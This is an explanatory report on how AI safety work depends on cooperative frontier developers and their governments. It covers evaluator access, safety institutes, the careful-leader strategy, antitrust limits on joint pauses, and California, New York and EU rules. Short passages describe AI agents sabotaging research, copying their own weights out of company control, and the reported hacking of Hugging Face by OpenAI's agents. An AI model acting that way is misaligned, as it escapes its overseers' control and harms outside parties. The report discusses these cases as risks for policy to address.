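# How AI safety strategies depend on a few cooperative developers and governments

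## What safety work needs from AI developers and their governments

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their makers did not intend. Some of this work needs nobody's permission. A university group can study a small model on its own computers, and a legislature can pass a law even if the industry opposes it. But much of the concern is about the most capable models, which few companies have. Companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability are called frontier developers, and safety work on their models usually depends on what they are willing to share.

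Cooperation here means that a developer or government voluntarily gives others the access, information or restraint they need to reduce AI risk. Cooperation can be partial, and it can change over time. A company may give outside testers an unreleased model but not let them examine its inner workings, and it may offer more or less the next year. Governments matter because every developer has at least one host government, which has legal power over the company by virtue of having the company, its staff or its computers in its territory.

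### Why outsiders need a developer's consent

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training produces. Whoever holds the file can run the model, alter it and record its internal activity as it runs. Most frontier developers keep the file on servers they control. Customers send text and receive answers, and the developer can log, limit or cut off this traffic. Anyone who wants more access than a customer has must ask the developer for it.

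Developers restrict access to some of the strongest models. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to security customers it has approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (November 2026). Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to any paying subscriber but requires organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same underlying model for cybersecurity and biomedical work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

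Companies use new models internally before announcing them. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The testing organisation Apollo Research (2025) named this practice internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it, and called its governance a blind spot. METR is another non-profit that tests frontier models. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that an AI agent used inside a company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, and that a test just before public release would come too late to catch this. In METR's view, secrecy adds to the problem because the public bears a risk it does not know about. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that the larger the gap between internal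 and public models, the harder it is for society to understand what AI can do and to react in time.

Outsiders also depend on developers for facts about a model, such as what data went into it, what the company's own tests found and which safeguards are switched on. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of each model's capabilities and risks. Both states, like the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also ask for reporting on the risks of internal use. Developers decide what else to disclose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators get limited information, much of which they cannot verify. The European code calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators but does not specify what that means in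 practice.

### Four channels that rest on consent

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, so they need access to its internals. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also opens the weights and the internal activity, and in its fuller versions lets the tester retrain the model to see what changes. Charnock and colleagues use the term grey-box access for levels between the two, such as access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Deeper access can expose dangerous abilities that questioning alone misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of AI companies, describes outsiders' access beyond the black box as "currently highly limited". Companies are reluctant to grant it because weights can leak, and even next-word probabilities can reveal a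 model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with interfaces that expose some internals without handing over the weights, though the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

In pre-deployment testing, a developer lets outsiders examine a model before its public release. The testers try to get the model to do dangerous things, such as planning a cyberattack, and report what they find. The developer then decides what to fix and whether to release the model. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) describes, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out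 a request if it refuses. Testers who must wait for release get the commercial product, whose guardrails hide the upper limit of its abilities and whose usage caps may keep them from running enough trials to be sure of a result. Even testers with early access have little time. Apollo Research and the British government's testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues say that testers usually get days rather than weeks.

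Developers restrain themselves through voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law enforces. The most developed kind is the frontier safety framework, in which a company sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of a dozen companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. The frameworks share a core in which the company names a level of capability that would pose severe risk, lists the protections it would then need against theft and misuse, and commits to halting deployment if a model reaches that level before the protections are in place. A law that requires companies to publish a framework does not by itself determine how strict it must be. These promises are also hard to check from outside, which is one reason Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed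 in September 2026 that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators could help check whether companies keep their other commitments, but their access would also depend on voluntary cooperation at first.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, usually without power to compel access or block a release. The two with the most access are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. An institute can use classified facilities and specialists from other parts of government in its tests, which a private firm cannot. Developers may also trust it with private material, and AISI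 credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Yet AISI is not a regulator, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* pointed out in November 2026. The report said that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents, and does not oblige a company to act when the public assessment of a model is worse than its own. CAISI's position is not much firmer. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that it had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026. Most other countries have less access. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could examine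 almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

### The frontier developers in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable AI models. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead a widely used index of model capability run by Artificial Analysis (2026), which then ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain some legal authority over the laboratory's staff. However, the parent company is American, and press accounts generally describe Britain as having no major developer.

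Which developers count as frontier developers is partly a matter of judgment. Tom's Hardware counts five major American laboratories, adding Microsoft and xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX. El Periódico's *Quién es quién en la carrera* (2026) lists 13 leading developers of generative AI, six of them American, six Chinese and one from the European Union. The Chinese developers matter here not only because of their number but also because several of them publish their models' weights.

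An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and study. The strongest on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it about three months behind the best publicly available model with private weights. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Raschka could compare only public models, and the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

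Researchers do not need a company's permission to study an open-weight model. They have white-box access from the day of release, and no company can withdraw it. Other organisations can also host and modify such a model, as *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) noted of an earlier Kimi version. This makes misuse hard to limit, because the developer cannot recall the file or make users keep the safeguards on. A company can also publish weights without cooperating in other ways, such as letting anyone test the model before release or revealing how it trained the model.

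### What a safety strategy may be assuming

A plan that counts on cooperation usually contains three separate assumptions, and it helps to pull them apart:

1. The developer is willing to give the access, information or restraint that the plan needs.
2. The developer's host government permits it.
3. The willing developer is at the frontier.

Safety testing needs government permission as well as willing developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that British access resumed after 17 days. The companies may have been as willing as before to work with British testers. An earlier US intervention also affected ordinary customers. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls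 to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and customers everywhere lost the model for 19 days, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026).

The assumption about the frontier is easy to overlook because it has mostly held. Suppose a company opened its models completely, with its government's approval, but trailed the leader by two years. Researchers could still learn a great deal from those models about how such systems work, but not what the leader's next model can do. A promise by the trailing company to hold back would also do little to slow the leader.

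Safety plans differ in how much they depend on each assumption. Interpretability research needs only a willing company whose models resemble the leader's, even if that company is somewhat behind. Testing meant to catch a dangerous new capability before any other developer has it requires all three assumptions to hold at once for the same company. An agreement to slow down requires even more, because every developer close to the lead has to take part.

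### Four ways the position could shift

The leading developer may stay ahead but give testers less time or loosen a safety promise, perhaps because a rival is gaining or investors are impatient. Outsiders may be slow to notice, since each change can be small and the developer doesn't have to announce it.

A less willing domestic rival may overtake a cooperative developer. The host government and its laws stay the same, but safety work then depends on agreements with a different company, which may have promised less. The lead changes often. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the group's capability index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. A change of leader sets back safety work only if the new leader cooperates less, and so far the lead has often passed between companies that all accept some outside testing.

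A government may also stop a company from sharing with anyone, or redirect its cooperation to benefit others, typically the host government's own agencies. AISI wrote in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. An American official could see no loss to safety in such an arrangement, even though it shuts out British testers.

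Finally, a foreign or open-weight developer may take the lead ("foreign" here means outside the countries whose testers now have the most access). A foreign company with private weights would answer to a different host government, and the existing agreements would not bind it. If an open-weight developer led, anyone could study the best model, but no one could withdraw it after release. Moonshot is both foreign and open-weight, but Amazon's Ergo shows that a developer can be one without the other. One of these shifts can also cause another. For example, a government that keeps its own leading company's model off the market for long enough may let a foreign competitor take the lead.

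### The questions in dispute

Few people deny that the dependence exists, but they disagree on how to respond, and the disagreement does not divide neatly between industry and government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) calls for a law requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The British government would gain from such a requirement but has so far preferred voluntary agreements, keeping legislation as an option. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, by contrast, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Amodei supports voluntary standards partly because AI is moving fast and laws take time to pass, so he thinks companies should start while legislation is under way. Others would focus on safeguards that work regardless of who leads AI development.

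Much of this depends on questions of fact. How much can outsiders learn from a model's behaviour alone, or from open-weight models a few months behind the best? If they can learn most of what they need, a developer's refusal to cooperate does comparatively little harm to safety work. Would testing arrangements and public promises still be kept after a change of government, or in a quarter when keeping them is expensive? How likely is it that a company or country that does not cooperate will take the lead? Would helping today's more cooperative developers stay ahead make that less likely, or only speed up the race? If the lead did change hands, which parts of current safety work would stop, and which would continue much as before?

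## The case for keeping cooperative developers in front

If safety work depends on what the leading developer will share, an obvious response is to help a cooperative developer lead. Supporters want a company that takes the dangers seriously to build the most capable models, then use its position to lower the risk from everyone's AI. Some also want governments to protect that lead against foreign competitors. The strategy divides people who worry about AI because it means helping a company build the technology they worry about.

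### What a careful leader could do

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists successful but careful AI companies as one of four ways to lower the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend. The other three are alignment research (work on giving AI the intended aims), standards and monitoring, and information security. He argues that a careful company can do some good just by being competitive, because it earns money to spend on safety and works out practices that rivals can copy more easily than they could invent their own. He thinks a lead of several months would help far more, because the company could set AI systems of roughly human ability to work on alignment research, or on demonstrations of danger convincing enough to change minds. Karnofsky calls helping AI companies the trickiest item on the list and the one with the greatest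 downside. He also discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder.

AI safety researcher Josh Clymer's plan for a responsible developer is to scale up aggressively first, then use its lead to work on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason for leaving the slowdown until late. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then could neither act coherently on their own nor deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers, whereas they can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

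Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* had already applied similar reasoning in April 2025 to the study of how AI models work internally. He described a race between this understanding and the models' growing intelligence. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features (internal patterns that correspond to concepts) in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in models within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

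He wanted to use export controls on chips to close some of that gap. If the controls gave democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, those countries could spend part of that time on interpretability and still reach very powerful AI first. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach it at the same time, and he thought neither would then dare to slow down.

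All three men rely on much the same reasoning. A company that is ahead can stop to fix a problem without a rival overtaking it. It meets new dangers first and can publish the evidence. It also has the strongest models, which are the most informative to study and the most useful as research assistants. Rivals also notice what it does, an effect Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

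A company in second place can also exert this pull, though less strongly, as Amodei concedes. But it has no lead to use, so the case for being first, rather than just near the front, rests mostly on the time a lead provides and on having the best models.

### What Anthropic's delay bought

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety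 research is exempt, so safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before capabilities researchers can.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran these measures through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if developers observe it throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, because it delays every new model instead of one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning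 AI far more capable than people. Both analyses also covered a 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require of all frontier companies.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
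| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

These figures all come from one forecasting model, so their agreement proves little, and Lifland stresses the high uncertainty. For the longer wait, he also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, his estimates fall well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. As Gould and Bostock explain, researchers waiting for a new model keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. There may also be little time left to extend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's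 human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

The estimate of two to three days measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it does not settle whether the delay was worthwhile. Anthropic wanted the delay mainly for security and alignment work. A thief could give stolen weights to someone less careful, so a few weeks of security work might protect a lead of several months.

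Outsiders cannot check much of this. The commentator behind Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day when pretraining begins. He still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But even a real delay could have been convenient for Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

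There is better evidence that Anthropic can influence its rivals. On September 12, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would do so too, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But OpenAI had its own reasons to act. Its agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, and a researcher's viral resignation from Anthropic that week had put both companies under pressure. Anthropic's example may have influenced the content of OpenAI's promise more than the decision to make one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the companies have so far given evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

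### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this makes the strategy not worth pursuing, because Anthropic's race toward superintelligence gives others a reason to race as well, and he considers even its own safety standards woefully inadequate. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said his company was pursuing AI that improves itself because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, said that some developers carry on because they feel locked in a race with people they consider less responsible, which several companies can believe about one another at once.

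A careful company might also encourage the rest by making AI development seem respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) recounts a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira said that if Anthropic's people are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

Karnofsky replies that a careful company can keep its effect on the race small by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals already have. That argument has been harder to make since Anthropic took the lead in November. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

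Another defence is that, although the company adds some speed, AI would be more likely to go badly without it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, offered an example in which AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and about 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome. The example leaves out the harm from the extra speed. Suppose a careful company has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. Before counting that harm, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If its presence speeds everyone up enough to lower that chance by more than about seven points, it would do better to leave. Nobody has measured the gain or the harm well, and much of the disagreement is about which is larger.

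ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a leading American company that slows down is less likely to lose its lead to Chinese developers than it seems, because they make much of their progress by following American companies. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have already shown to work. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. By the same reasoning, a careful leader that releases its best models quickly also speeds up its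 competitors.

Lifland doubts that any lead on this scale is enough. He thinks developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have the United States resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. His fallback is close to the careful-leader strategy, so part of the dispute is about what to try first.

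### Whether caution can survive at the front

Only large technology companies and big investors can pay to train frontier models. Some critics doubt that these backers will keep funding a company that might shelve a product for the public good. If they are right, the companies still at the frontier are the ones that put profit first, whatever their founders intended. Critics usually cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered jobs to him and his staff, and within days he was back in charge. Safety is often good for profit, since customers want reliable products, but the two conflict when caution means a long delay or an outside rule.

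Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead. He has said, for instance, that it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. Investors did not seem to mind the November delay. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The delay also tested investors only mildly, because Anthropic had released new models three weeks earlier and kept selling them. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) think that calls for caution may even have helped the companies appeal to investors before their share listings, so a company could profit from looking careful as long as its products arrive on time.

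Another objection is that safety research could put reckless companies ahead. Suppose researchers invent a new test that no law requires. Cautious companies adopt it and lose months whenever a model fails. Reckless ones skip it, release sooner and attract more investment, then use their better models to speed up the next round of research. Their lead grows with each round. People who make this argument want to spend more on lobbying and policy, so that every company has to meet the same standard.

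The strength of this case depends on the safety tax, the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. Even a careless company will adopt a safeguard if the tax is close to zero or the safeguard improves the product. Karnofsky takes seriously the danger that careless companies will overtake cautious ones, but thinks careless companies may also struggle to attract talent and customers, which would slow them down or push them to adopt some standards, though weaker ones. The argument also assumes that cautious companies fall behind, which is doubtful. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution and is at or near the top of the capability rankings. Either caution has slowed it little so far or it has not been very cautious, and we can't tell which from the rankings.

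### The charge that Anthropic is not careful

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by many prominent people. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories a rare coalition. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster.

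Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic is safe. In February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. In its filing for a share sale, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

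In his November 30 essay, Amodei admits to many mistakes but says the record supports the strategy. He rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong.

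Someone who favours a careful leader could agree with the signatories that Anthropic is unsafe and still prefer it to whichever company would lead in its place. The signatories name no safer candidate, and several of them founded or run AI companies. Their complaint about self-improvement is harder to answer, because under Clymer's plan a responsible developer would also scale aggressively. Until such a developer starts to use up its lead, outsiders will struggle to tell it apart from any other company in the race. Karnofsky wrote that until AI becomes truly dangerous, a company can nearly always argue that it must move fast today to do good later, and that he knew of no failsafe way to decide how far to trust its leaders.

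### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

A company that slows down alone loses part of its lead, so it would much rather its rivals slowed down too. In the United States, antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to do this together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons behind them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, and avoiding a catastrophe may not count as a benefit to competition.

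Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that a joint pause is hard to defend under antitrust law because companies that agree to stop developing certain models are agreeing to restrict output, which is a classic offence. A company that pauses by itself does not face this problem because it has made no agreement. Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power and common standards. Uncertainty about the law can discourage even these. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, they used only models already on the market, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

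The risk became concrete on September 18, 2026, when paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them. Their main evidence, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), is that Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) noted,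 to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. Their case depends on showing that the executives' statements amounted to an agreement.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, which asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from the harshest antitrust treatment but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow temporary pauses tied to specific dangers, with a public process for reviewing them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

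Developers are proposing limits that would raise the same legal question. Pachocki wants them to commit to common ceilings based partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a stronger model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that companies could game the measure. Companies that adopted such a ceiling by agreement would be promising one another to hold back their products, whereas a ceiling imposed by Congress would not require an agreement between them.

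## The case for legal duties and agreements between states

A limit set by law also binds companies that would never have volunteered for it. For this reason, many people who worry about AI want safety work to be compulsory, so that it depends less on which company leads or how its executives feel about testing. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter (ARI, 2026) in which it and many other organisations urged the US Senate to support compulsory independent audits and safety standards set and enforced by the government. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of openness, but pointed out that the companies themselves decide how far those promises go.

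A country can do little to enforce its laws against a developer that neither operates nor sells there. Some supporters of legal duties therefore also want agreements between rival states, especially the United States and China.

### What the laws already require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They must also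 report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law makes a previously voluntary promise binding, but the company still decides what to promise. It can loosen the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must describe its approach to outside assessment, but it does not have to admit any assessor. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the industry objected, and its author left the audits out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive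 Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Legislators then weakened SB 53 further. A California Assembly analysis shows that they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal models confidential.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, so New York can adjust some requirements without passing a new law. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

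The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

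The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

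| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Developers of models presumed or found to pose systemic risk |
| What they must do | Publish and follow a framework; report risks and incidents | Similar, plus register and pay for oversight | Test models, reduce risks, secure weights, report incidents |
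| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of California's duties, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. California's law may still influence companies through publicity and the risk of lawsuits, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model.

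### Pre-emption and the bill one senator stopped

The Trump administration wants Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, argued that 50 different state regimes would stifle innovation and endanger America's lead (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). The White House plan of March 2026 would bar states from regulating AI development.

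The administration has also tried to act without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal rules. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November, so SB 53 still stands. But pressure can work without a statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

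In the House of Representatives, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would put duties like California's into federal law and add reviews by government-licensed independent organisations. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws with weaker requirements, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. An earlier attempt at broad pre-emption of state laws lost in the Senate by 99 votes to 1, so a bill that simply removed state protections would probably struggle too.

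The Senate came closest to acting on September 29, when Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked it to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would have made safety reviews of advanced AI mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that separate bipartisan talks had also stalled by that day. Senators then left Washington until after the elections.

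One objection is weak evidence of how a majority would have voted. Warner's case is also not extreme. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) quotes him comparing testing before release to the safety rules for drugs and cars, and saying that the country cannot rely on the "goodwill" of technology executives. But even the new Senate may not pass such a bill. Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill if it passed. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

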